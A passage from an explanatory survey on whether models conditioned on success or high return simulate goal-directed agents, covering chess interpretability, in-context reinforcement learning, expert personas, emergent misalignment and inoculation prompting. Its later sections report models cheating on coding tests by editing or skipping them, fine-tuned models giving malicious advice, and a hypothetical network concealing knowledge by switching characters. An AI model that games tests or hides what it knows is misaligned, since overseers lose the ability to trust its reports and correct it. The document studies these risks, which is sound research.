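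### Robots that receive a yes or no

*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence that uses conditioning in a more restrained way. The model takes camera images, instructions, and a mark showing whether an action was better than expected, and it outputs movements. To produce these marks, the developers train a value function to estimate how well a task is going, then compute each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the estimate for that situation. At run time, the model receives the mark for a better action.

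A yes-or-no input removes the problem of the impossible target, since a user can't ask for more than "better than expected", and the records contain plenty of examples of that. The condition can still be exaggerated. A technique called guidance compares the model's predictions with and without the mark and multiplies the difference. With a weight of β, the probability of an action becomes proportional to

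p(a) · (p(a | better) / p(a))^β,

where p(a) is its probability without the mark. For a single decision, this is the same as Brun and Sun's formula for β rounds of retraining on successes, with the difference that no new experience corrects the model's errors along the way. The developers warn that high weights can push movements to the extremes of what the model has seen, which they describe as aggressive behaviour. They avoided relying on it.

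The improvement comes instead from repeating the process. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a method called RECAP, which combines demonstrations, human corrections and the results of the robot's own attempts, updates the policy on the whole batch, and then has the robot collect more data. Each round can contain better actions than the last, so the standard for "better than expected" rises. This is the retraining loop of the Shutdown Game applied to physical work, with people checking the robot between rounds.

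### How much skill a high request adds

When a model is trained once on a fixed dataset, requesting a high score reliably produces the best behaviour in the data, and careful sampling can make that behaviour more consistent than any demonstrator's. The gain can be large, as in chess. Requesting scores far above those in the data has mostly brought no further improvement, and the best-known exception, Seaquest, probably comes from a mismatch of units. On the robot benchmarks, the clear gains over a mediocre demonstrator came from a learned value function. The developers of the physical robot also rely on new experience during training.

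So in these experiments, requesting extreme scores did not make the model act like an optimizer that was missing from its training data. This is only weak evidence about language models, however, because internet text describes many highly capable actors, while a record of one robot's movements gives no evidence that a much better actor exists.

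## Is there a simulated agent with a goal inside the model?

A score alone can't show whether a model is simulating an agent. A model that wins at chess might be continuing the play of someone who wants to win, or it might have learned a good response for each kind of position, and either way it would score the same. To tell these apart, researchers have to look inside the network, or change something and see how the behaviour changes.

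### What would count as evidence

Four observations would support the idea that the predictor simulates an agent with a goal:

- The network's internal state contains an estimate of the actor's skill.
- It contains a representation of the actor's goal.
- The network computes the consequences of possible actions before it chooses one.
- Altering any of these changes the behaviour to match. If a researcher swaps the goal, for example, the model heads for the new one.

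The rival account is that the network uses a large collection of rules that link a situation and a requested return to an action, without searching. A rule such as "if a knight can attack two pieces at once, move it there" is general enough to work in chess positions that nobody has played before. Rules like these can also explain some of the observations. For example, a network with one set of rules for beginners and another for experts needs an estimate of skill to choose between them. Look-ahead is harder to explain in this way.

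Researchers mostly use probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from the network's activations, the numbers the network computes between its input and output. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. An intervention overwrites some activations partway through the computation. If the output then changes as predicted, the network was using those activations.

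### An estimate of the player's skill

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two networks much as Zhang and colleagues trained theirs, to predict the next character in the text of 16 million human games from Lichess, an online chess server. The networks had 25 and 50 million parameters, and their input did not include the players' ratings.

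He then trained a probe to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network. The same kind of probe was right 69.3% of the time on a network with random weights, so some of a player's skill is readable from the moves with almost no processing, and training accounts for the other 21 points of accuracy.

To find out whether the network uses the estimate, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 high-skill games and 2,000 low-skill games and took the difference. He added this "skill vector" to the network's activations, or subtracted it, and had the network play 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish, which plays at a rating of about 1300. The larger network scored as follows, with a draw counting as half a win:

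| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

In the second row, the games began with twenty random moves, which look like very weak play, and the probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. The network apparently continued them as weak players would, although it could play much better, as it did once Karvonen raised its estimate of the players' skill. A real network thus made the same inference from evidence to actor as in the arcade example, but the inference was wrong because no weak player had made those moves.

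Adding the vector barely helped in normal games. Karvonen suggests that the average game in the training data, rated 1690, was already above the network's own ability, so there was little to gain from a higher skill estimate.

The experiment is good evidence for an internal estimate of skill that affects play, but much weaker evidence for a goal. Chess players have an aim, unlike the writers in Andreas's artificial encyclopedia, but nearly all of them have the same one, so the network never has to work out what a particular player wants. A network that had learned separate habits for weak and strong players would also produce these numbers. Subtracting the vector might damage the network's play generally instead of making it imitate a weak player convincingly, though Karvonen checked that over 98% of its moves stayed legal.

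He also deleted a piece from the network's internal representation of the board in 5,000 positions, without changing the text of the game. Of the moves the network then chose, 92% were legal on the altered board, compared with about 41% without the intervention. So the network uses an internal model of the position to pick its moves, which it would need whether it was planning or following good rules of thumb.

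### How a requested return reaches the action

Unlike those networks, the small model examined in Joseph Bloom's *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023) received a target return, the score it was asked to achieve. Its task was to cross a grid to a goal square while obstacles moved at random. Reaching the goal earned up to 1 point, less if it took longer, and walking into a wall or an obstacle subtracted 1 point and ended the episode. The training data were the episodes that a standard reinforcement learning agent produced while learning. The network had a single layer with two attention heads, which are components that move information from one part of the input to another. Its only inputs were the current view and the target return.

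When asked for −1, the model walked into obstacles. When asked for 0, it stayed alive but kept away from the goal until time ran out. When asked for 0.9, it went to the goal. It followed requests between 0 and 0.9 poorly.

Bloom found that most of this behaviour came from linking a requested return and an object in front of the model to a particular action. He switched off parts of the network one at a time to see which behaviour disappeared. Without one attention head, the model hit obstacles when asked for a return of 0.9, and without the other it entered the goal from above when asked for −1. Avoiding the goal from the left depended on a different part of the network. An agent that wanted to avoid the goal would presumably do so from any direction, so these separate mechanisms favour the account with stored rules.

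The way Bloom encoded the view also shaped the model's behaviour. He represented each object by a number, 8 for the goal and 6 for an obstacle, so the network received similar inputs for the two. As a result, the simulated agent in early versions avoided the goal as well as obstacles. Bloom fixed this by training the network more often on the last step of each episode.

This model had one layer and no memory, so it had almost no room for planning. Bloom describes his analysis as a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence, and he saw no strong reason to expect such a clean division of labour in larger models.

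### A model of one agent at two levels of randomness

Bloom next trained a three-layer model called MemoryDT, described in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* (2023). The player starts beside a key or a ball and walks down a corridor that ends with a key on one side and a ball on the other. Going to the object that matches the first one earns a reward, and going to the other ends the episode without a reward. By the end of the corridor the first object is out of sight, so the player has to remember it.

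The data were 24,000 episodes by one agent that could solve the task. In a third of them it acted normally, and in the rest Bloom raised the sampling temperature to 5, which made its choices much more random. He calls the resulting model an agent simulator because it learned to continue the behaviour of both versions of the agent.

MemoryDT goes to the matching object when a user asks for a return of 0.90 and to the wrong one when the user asks for 0. The second result is relevant to the worry about conditioning because the recorded agent never aimed to fail. It failed when the extra randomness sent it the wrong way. Conditioning on a return of 0 selects those accidents, and the model reproduces them as if it were heading for the wrong object on purpose. This is the route on Christiano's list in which a model predicts actions from a consequence.

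Other behaviour in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* is mixed evidence for a simulated agent with a goal. In one of the four possible layouts, a model asked for a reward of 0.90 hesitates at the end of the corridor, turns round to look at the first object again, and then collects the reward. An agent that wanted the reward and had lost track of the object would do the same. But when the same model is asked for a reward of 0 in the same place, it turns towards the wrong object 88% of the time, so it still has the information about which object was which.

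The model also seems to choose a side once at the end of the corridor and then keep to it. If a user turns it towards the side it did not prefer, it walks forward anyway, except in the layout where it looks back. An agent that was still pursuing the right object would turn round. The network may have learned only that players facing an object walk towards it. A wrong turn is also evidence that the more random version of the agent is playing, so pushing the model off its usual path may make it simulate that version, as Bloom suggests.

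In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (2023), Bloom and a collaborator looked for the model's record of the first object. They found a direction in the model's internal representation that separated keys from balls, wherever the object appeared in its view. Adding two decoy objects of the opposite kind to the model's first view had, in most cases, 80% to 90% of the effect of swapping the object. Changing the internal representation along this direction also usually sent the model to the other side, but failed to do so in one arrangement of the two objects when the requested return was high.

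So altering an internal representation can redirect the model, as we would expect if it simulated an agent with a goal. But the decision depends only on which object came first, which side that object is on now, and whether the requested return is high or low. A table with eight entries could store the decision for every combination, so we can't tell from this task whether the model has a goal or a stored rule. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* also does not establish how the requested return affects the decision.

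### Look-ahead in a chess network

The strongest evidence that a network computes the consequences of actions comes from a model that never received a target return. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program that combines a neural network with search. Without the search, the network chooses each move in one pass and still reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

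In one of the researchers' chess positions, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn has to take it. White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A player who doesn't look ahead sees only that the knight is lost. The researchers asked whether the network, when it chose the knight move, was already using information about the later rook move to h4.

They collected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version of it failed, since these were the most likely to need look-ahead. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position in which a different move was best. They ran the network on both positions and copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original. If the network's preference for the correct move dropped sharply, that square had held information the network needed.

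Copying the activations at one of the later layers for the square of the player's own next move, h4 in the example, lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% to 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate one. Setting a single number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. Blocking them from passing on what a rook would do once it reached h4 had an effect at least that large in 60% of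 the puzzles tested. A probe also predicted the player's move two turns ahead, counting the opponent's reply as a turn, with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

It is hard to see how rules about only the present position could produce these results. However, Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that reward calculation, and in 83% of them the opponent's reply lands on the square the first move went to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. They also followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

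*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several lines of play and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead it looks varies greatly with the position.

A network may work out the consequences of its possible moves and still play the one that its training made habitual. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reran the tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to learn whether look-ahead had failed on them or had worked but been overridden by something else. The study concludes, in its subtitle, that learned priors override look-ahead.

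How much of this applies to conditioning depends on how the network learned. According to Jenner and colleagues, this version trained by supervised learning on the results of searches that an earlier version had run. It was therefore learning to predict a planner, much like the network in the invented example of a chess program that looks six moves ahead. In this real case, that training produced planning, at least over a few moves.

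But all the network's examples came from one kind of strong player, so it never had to infer which player it was continuing, and no request could switch its look-ahead on or off. To connect the result to conditioning, researchers could train a network on games by players who calculate and players who don't, ask it for different scores, and repeat the h4 intervention at each requested score. If the intervention's effect grew with the requested score, asking for a high score would be selecting a planner. If the effect stayed the same while the play improved, it would be selecting better habits.

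### Imitating an agent that is still learning

The players recorded in all these experiments have roughly constant skill within a game. A sequence model can also train on long records of a program that is still learning, and the model might learn to improve in the same way.

*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "in-context reinforcement learning" for agents that solve new tasks without changing their weights, by conditioning on additional context such as their past actions and observations.

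Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, built a model of this kind in three steps:

1. They ran a standard reinforcement learning program on many separate tasks and saved everything it did on each, in order.
2. They trained a transformer to predict the next action in these histories from the observations, actions and rewards before it. The stretches of history were long enough to span several episodes.
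3. They put the finished transformer into a new task with an empty context, carried out its predicted actions, and let the context fill up with its own attempts and rewards.

The method doesn't use a target return. But a program that has been learning for a while plays better than one that has just started, so an accurate predictor must infer from the history how much the program has learned and what it would do next. If the model makes these predictions from its own history, its play should improve.

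In the simplest tasks, called Dark Room, an agent moves around a nine-by-nine grid. One square gives a reward, but the agent can't see which. The model's rewards rose from one episode to the next until it played about as well as a method that had trained by interacting with the tasks directly. It also did well on a harder version in which the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. There are 6,561 combinations of key and door, and fewer than 2,000 appeared in training.

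As a control, Laskin and colleagues trained the same network only on the play of experts who had finished learning. In most settings that model neither explored nor improved. When they filled the context with mediocre play, the control stayed at roughly that level, while the model trained on learning histories kept improving until it was close to optimal. This improvement began to appear when the context covered about one episode, and near-optimal play required two to four.

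The model also learned faster than the program it imitated. In the grid tasks that program ran as 100 copies that learned together, and each copy's saved history showed an improvement that owed much to the other 99. A model that predicts such a history accurately has to improve at that rate on its own experience. In another test, Laskin and colleagues had only one copy but kept every tenth episode of its history, and again the model learned faster than the original. A predictor can therefore simulate a faster learner than any that ever existed, if the records show one. (The original program ended up slightly better, given enough time.)

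### The case for a simpler explanation

The forum post *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* disputes some readers' view that the paper had discovered an inner optimizer, meaning a trained network that itself runs an optimization process.

The objection is that the tasks are simple and nearly identical. The 81 Dark Room tasks differ only in the position of the rewarded square, so one success shows which task it is. A model can do well by moving more or less at random until it gets a reward, then going back to the square where it got it. The furthest square is eight steps from the starting point and an episode lasts 20 steps, so a model that follows this rule can reach the goal in every episode after its first success.

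The same rule explains the control. Every expert episode ended with a reward, so the expert data could not teach a model to respond to failure. The post's guess is that the control model picks a square from its training data and walks there over and over. According to the post, strong evidence for an inner optimizer would be a model trained on Dark Room learning a different kind of task in context, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes.

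The post is persuasive about Dark Room, and it makes the key-and-door result less impressive, since that task only requires remembering two places. Another experiment by Laskin and colleagues is a little harder to dismiss. They trained a model on the histories of a program that chose among ten slot machines over 100 turns. The rewards were mostly on odd-numbered machines during training and mostly on even-numbered ones in the test. The model still did almost as well as the program it had imitated, while the two comparison methods did not adapt. So it had learned to follow reward even to machines that had rarely paid in training. A short rule could do this too, such as playing the machine that has paid best so far and trying the others now and then. But that rule is itself a simple method of reinforcement learning, so the disagreement is partly about how simple an optimizer can be.

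In the replies to the post, one commenter asked why the model was so bad at imitating a bad player when its training data were full of them. They wondered whether copying successful episodes was so easy to learn that it displaced other behaviour, or whether a low sampling temperature favoured the more predictable, successful play. Another commenter wasn't surprised by the original claim, for reasons close to janus's thesis that a predictor can simulate optimizers.

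The experiments leave a gap in the evidence about motive that neither side discusses. The reward is for reaching the square, so getting the reward always coincides with doing the task. Turner's test for a reward optimizer requires a case in which the model can get the reward without doing the task.

### Predicting the best action instead of the learner's

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) change the transformer's prediction target in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict an optimal action from the current state and a set of recorded interactions with the task. The model therefore imitates an actor that already knows the optimal action, which the model itself must infer from the context.

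A model that only predicts what an expert would do can look curious, because sampling from its predictions makes it try options it is uncertain about. Suppose the context makes it 70% likely that the first of two slot machines is the better one. An accurate predictor of the best action then gives the first machine a probability of 70% and the second 30%, so if it samples from its predictions, it will try the second machine about three times in ten. As results come in, the probabilities move towards whichever machine is better.

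Training a Decision-Pretrained Transformer requires knowing the best action for every training task. The learning histories used in Algorithm Distillation include reward only as a record of what happened, whereas here reward determines which actions the model is trained to predict. The training signal therefore carries a preference for reward that the learning histories only describe. A Decision-Pretrained Transformer that behaves like a maximizer is thus weaker evidence that prediction alone can produce one than a model trained with Algorithm Distillation that does the same.

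### Language models that learn from rewards in their context

Language models have trained on far more varied records than these small networks, including many accounts of people learning by trial and error. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's language model Llama 3 70B three reinforcement learning tasks and looked for the method it was using. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time.

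Temporal difference learning, the method they report finding, is one of the basic techniques of reinforcement learning. The learner keeps an estimate of how much reward is still to come, and corrects it after every step by the error

δ = r + V(next state) − V(current state),

where r is the reward just received and V is the estimate. (Many versions also discount later rewards.) A player who expects 5 more points, receives 1, and now expects 6 more has an error of 1 + 6 − 5 = 2, so the first estimate was too low and should rise.

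If a network trained on text does this calculation on rewards in its prompt, a table of stored responses is a poor description of it, at least for these tasks. But the calculation only estimates reward, which doesn't determine what the model does with the estimate. A player trying to win picks the action with the highest estimate, but a player trying to lose, as MemoryDT seems to when asked for a reward of 0, could use the same estimates to pick the lowest.

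## Do language models take on a successful character's motives along with its skill?

What a language model does with its estimates of reward depends on the character it is continuing. If a user asks for the work of a successful author, the model has to infer how able the author is and also what the author wants. People condition language models on success in three main ways, which give the model different amounts of evidence about the author:

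- A prompt names an able author, for example "You are an expert in physics". The weights stay the same, and one sentence is all the evidence the model gets.
- A control token, which is a special marker in the text, indicates that the next passage earned a high rating. The model sees such markers throughout its training. At run time the user supplies the one for high ratings, much as a user gives a Decision Transformer a target return.
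- Fine-tuning continues the training on a selected set of outputs, such as the successful ones. This changes the weights, so the effect remains when the prompt mentions no author at all. Christiano's route through reinforcement learning is a close relative.

Researchers have tested skill mostly with prompts and motives mostly with fine-tuning, so a finding about one method is weak evidence about another.

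### Expert personas in prompts

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, asked nine open-weight models 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style test covering subjects from law to natural science. Before each question they assigned one of 162 roles, such as lawyer, software engineer or mother, to either the model or the person it was talking to. No role raised accuracy significantly above the models' scores without one, and some lowered it. Roles matching the question's subject did slightly better than those that didn't.

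They also found that accuracy rises if someone picks, for each question, the role that happened to do best on it. This could happen even if no role suited the question, because if 162 people guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would almost certainly be right. When the researchers tried to choose a good role in advance, they often did no better than by choosing at random.

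Expert personas did somewhat better in a larger test. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models on 21,575 questions from 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Personas caused no significant loss on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama 3.1 70B gained the most, doing better on 37% of the tasks and worse on none when the prompt named an expert in the right subfield. Gemma-2-27b did worse on 22% of the tasks and better on 11% when the prompt named a very narrow specialist.

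The same researchers gave the models personas with irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, which a predictor that inferred ability sensibly from a description would ignore. In the worst cases, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. They report the worst result in each group of irrelevant personas, which exaggerates the typical effect, but every task had at least 200 questions, so chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

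Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested twelve personas on six models in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge, fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model without a persona correctly calculated the probability that two dice total at least 3 as 35/36, but it miscounted the outcomes when given the persona of a maths expert.

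Personas did change the models' behavior. A safety-monitor persona raised a model's refusal rate on one set of jailbreak attempts from 53.2% to 70.9%, and expert personas improved the format and tone of written answers. Hu and colleagues think that a persona acts on what a model learned from being trained to follow instructions, and interferes with its recall of facts. They attribute reasoning models' gains on reasoning, coding and science to the longer prompt, because the gains appeared whichever persona it named.

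Andreas's Professor Smith prompt, by contrast, did make answers more truthful. The type of question may explain the difference. A model that has seen both the popular wrong answer to a TruthfulQA question and the true one can choose between them by inferring who is writing. On an exam question, describing the author can't supply a fact the model never learned. Developers also train assistants to answer as well as they can, so adding the word "expert" to a prompt changes little. Similarly, a higher estimate of skill helped Karvonen's chess network greatly after random moves but hardly at all in normal games.

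Simply asking a model to write as a capable author seldom makes it write as a more capable one, at least in open-weight models that are now well behind the leading systems.

### Tagging text as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, built conditioning into the training itself. Their method, conditional training, works in four steps:

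1. An automatic scorer rates each sentence or line of code in the training text.
2. A program inserts a marker for "good" before each segment that reaches a threshold, and a marker for "bad" before the rest.
3. The network trains on all of the text, markers included, by ordinary prediction.
4. At run time the user begins the text with the marker for "good".

They compare the method to the Decision Transformer. It has the same advantage of learning from poor records without copying them.

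The experiments used small networks, with 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.3 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The scorers measured offensive language, leaks of personal information and violations of a style guide for Python code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity of generated text was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training, about a thirteenth as much. Discarding the badly rated text did better than conditional training only on code style. Performance on standard language tests stayed about the same. Ordinary training followed by fine-tuning on the ratings reduced offensive text much less than using the ratings from the start.

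Conditioning on a good-or-bad marker selects only weakly. If half of all segments earn the "good" marker, then by the limit on conditioning, no kind of segment can become more than twice as likely. The marker mostly steers the model away from bad text rather than toward exceptional text, and the measured abilities did not rise.

A toxicity score also doesn't show the author's motives. A kind person and a careful manipulator can write equally polite sentences, and the scorer would rate them the same. Korbak and colleagues measured the scored properties and the model's general ability, neither of which distinguishes kindness from manipulation.

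### Narrow training and broad changes of character

The evidence on motives comes mainly from fine-tuning. In the insecure-code experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers in unrelated conversations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

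Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect well beyond code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on the answers and then gave each copy 44 other prompts, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. The copies trained on incorrect answers gave many such answers, and those trained on correct answers did not. For example, a copy trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

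Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than thousands of written examples and can't show a model how a villain talks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a representation of such a character and that the reward only had to elicit it. This is close to Christiano's suggestion that fine-tuning can shift a model into imitating an agent that would get a high reward. In its written reasoning, the original o3-mini often referred to itself as ChatGPT. After this training, it sometimes named another character, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona".

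They also looked for the character inside GPT-4o, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million components to find which ones became more active after training on incorrect answers. They then added each of the leading candidates to the original model's activations. The component with the strongest effect, which they call the toxic persona, responds in ordinary web text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed such answers.

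Several of the other strong components respond to sarcasm, including satirical advice that recommends reckless schemes. A model that gives terrible medical advice might be imitating a malicious character or a joker, and the two have very different motives. Models trained on absurdly wrong answers gave more satirical replies afterwards than models trained on subtly wrong ones, so different examples of bad conduct lead models to imitate different mixtures of characters.

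Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such components to their likely sources. In four open-weight models, they found that adding a single component could make up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text that matched the components, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the models learned the characters from human writing, though a matching document may not have taught the models anything.

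Wang and colleagues also reversed the change quickly. They trained the copy that had learned from insecure code on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, and nearly all of its misaligned answers disappeared. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well. Some other kinds of misbehaviour did not fall all the way back to their original level. The quick reversal suggests that the first round of training had mainly changed which character the model continued, since rebuilding a lost ability would probably take longer.

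### Why a narrow habit brings a whole character

Bayes' rule shows why the effect could spread so far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model divides its probability among three characters before training, and each training example contains insecure code nobody asked for.

| Character | Prior | Chance of insecure code | Probability after two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful assistant | 98.99% | 1% | 1.2% |
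| Malicious programmer | 1% | 90% | 97.8% |
| Good assistant that only writes bad code | 0.01% | 90% | 1.0% |

The third character would behave well outside code, but it is a hundred times rarer than the malicious one. Because both fit the insecure code equally well, their ratio stays at a hundred to one however many examples the model sees. The score in the arcade game failed to separate honest programs from tampering ones for the same reason.

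Real networks don't follow this calculation closely. The researchers used thousands of examples, and the trained models remained aligned on many questions. Wang and colleagues cite a separate study in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. The starting point seems to matter, as in the table. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a question before the narrow training could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

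Beliefs can spread in a similar way. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compares models trained on reactions that imply opposite beliefs, such as being competent or incompetent. In five runs across three model families, those trained towards incompetence answered "I don't know" 7 to 16 percentage points more often than those trained towards competence, and were 9 to 14 points more likely to stop after being told they were wrong. The paper excludes one measure from its evidence of changed behaviour because it overlapped with what the training replies already did. These results concern how a character sees itself, which is closer to a motive than exam accuracy is, but is not an aim.

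### Training prompts that account for the behaviour

All three characters in the table would write insecure code if the user asked for it, so insecure code written on request is no evidence of which one is answering. Inoculation prompting is based on this idea. Developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leave it out when they use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first showed this with a harmless case. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts were ordinary, the model learned both habits. When each training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

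The next experiments used three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another contained reward hacking, and the third contained only unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misaligned answers on all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset.

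Tan and colleagues offer two connected explanations. The prompt may account for the examples, so that the model doesn't infer malice from them. It also makes the examples less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the weights.

Their control prompts support this. A prompt that described the code errors worked, while a similarly worded prompt that did not mention them failed. In another test, a prompt that relied on the fact that a character called Alice always writes in capitals worked as an inoculation only after they had taught the model that fact. But malice is a less natural explanation for the recorder solos, since an odd taste in music is poor evidence that somebody wants to harm people. Tan and colleagues can only suppose that the model associates them with malice too.

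Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to reward hacking. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen-2-7B, on programming problems for which every example solution cheated by returning the answer that the visible test expected. Ordinary training taught the model to cheat. When the training prompts explicitly asked for code that passes only the given test, the model cheated less and solved more problems correctly. Two of the four prompts left it better at solving problems than before training. The researchers think it still learned syntax and how to follow instructions from these examples.

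In most of their settings, the prompts that best drew out the bad behaviour before training also prevented it best afterwards, as the account of surprise predicts. Qwen-2-7B itself was the exception. None of the prompts made the untrained model cheat, yet they still worked. The method was also sensitive to wording. In a test of flattery, telling a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct made it agree with wrong answers less often, but "respond as if" worked much less well. A model reasoning about characters would presumably treat the two phrases alike.

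Inoculation also doesn't fully remove the behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that the sentence "You write insecure code", given at run time, could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model, even though the sentence doesn't ask for malice and had not appeared in training. The model had learned to show the malicious character only in certain contexts.

Someone who selects successful outputs for fine-tuning faces the same choice of context. If nothing in the prompt permits cheating, a transcript of a model cheating to pass a test is evidence of an assistant that cheats, but if the prompt says that any way of passing is acceptable, it is evidence of one that follows instructions.

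### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues cite these findings as evidence for their persona selection model. In a strict version, which they call "fine-tuning = conditioning", each training example counts as evidence about a hidden author, and the finished model is still a pure predictor, with updated probabilities for who that author is.

When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Paperclip-making is a stock example of a misaligned goal in writing about AI, and they find it extremely implausible that Anthropic's post-training would have encouraged it. They also cite Tice and others, who found that an assistant behaved worse when its training text included more descriptions of malign AI, and better when it included more descriptions of benign AI. If models borrow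 aims from stories about AI, asking for the work of a superhumanly successful AI could also elicit the aims that writers usually give such a machine.

Marks and colleagues doubt that their model is complete, and their experiments show that the strict version is too simple. In one, a user lists two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one that it dislikes, and says that a coin flip will decide between them. The text stops in the user's turn, before the result, and the network has to continue it. An accurate predictor should give heads and tails about the same probability, as the model typically did before its later training. In one example, the Assistant's preferences affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's prediction, and it continued with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time.

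They describe three rival accounts of where such behaviour comes from:

- On the operating-system view, the network has no aims and only runs characters. The coin result would be a leak, in which the Assistant's traits colour everything the network writes.
- On the shoggoth view, named after a monster in horror fiction, the network is an agent with alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant like an actor. Understanding the character would then not be enough to predict the system.
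- On the router view, later training adds a simple mechanism for choosing among characters, and this mechanism can pursue a goal that none of the characters has.

The router view matters most for reward. If developers train a model to keep users engaged, the network might learn to switch to whichever character holds a given user's attention. The system as a whole would then act as if it wanted engagement, even though no character did. Similarly, a network might learn to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics by switching to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. The network would conceal what it knows without any character lying. A test of each character's motives would miss both cases.

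Marks and colleagues give other reasons to doubt their model. Reinforcement learning can teach networks to pursue goals from random starting weights, as it does in chess and Go programs, with no characters to draw on. More post-training might therefore add goals that don't belong to any persona, although they did not notice their model predicting worse during 2025, when such training grew greatly. Researchers may also find the components a network learned from its original text easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence in the model's favour.

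The account is also hard to refute. When an assistant claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, Marks and colleagues attribute the mistake to a limited network simulating a sensible character badly. Strange conduct therefore rarely counts against the account, even though human-like conduct supports it. The researchers accept conduct as contrary evidence only if it serves some purpose other than portraying the character. The coin flip comes close to that, but the operating-system view can explain it as a leak.

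### Reward hacking and the wish for reward

Models that have learned to cheat for a score are the most direct case, because one obvious explanation is that they are simulating a character that wants reward. Wang and colleagues studied two such models. One was GPT-4o, which they fine-tuned on 6,000 artificial examples of code that passed its tests by changing them, skipping them or writing in the expected answers. The other, from the o3-mini family, had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on programming tasks because its grader did not detect changes to the tests. By the end of training it tried to cheat about 80% of the time, while a copy trained with a stricter grader almost never did.

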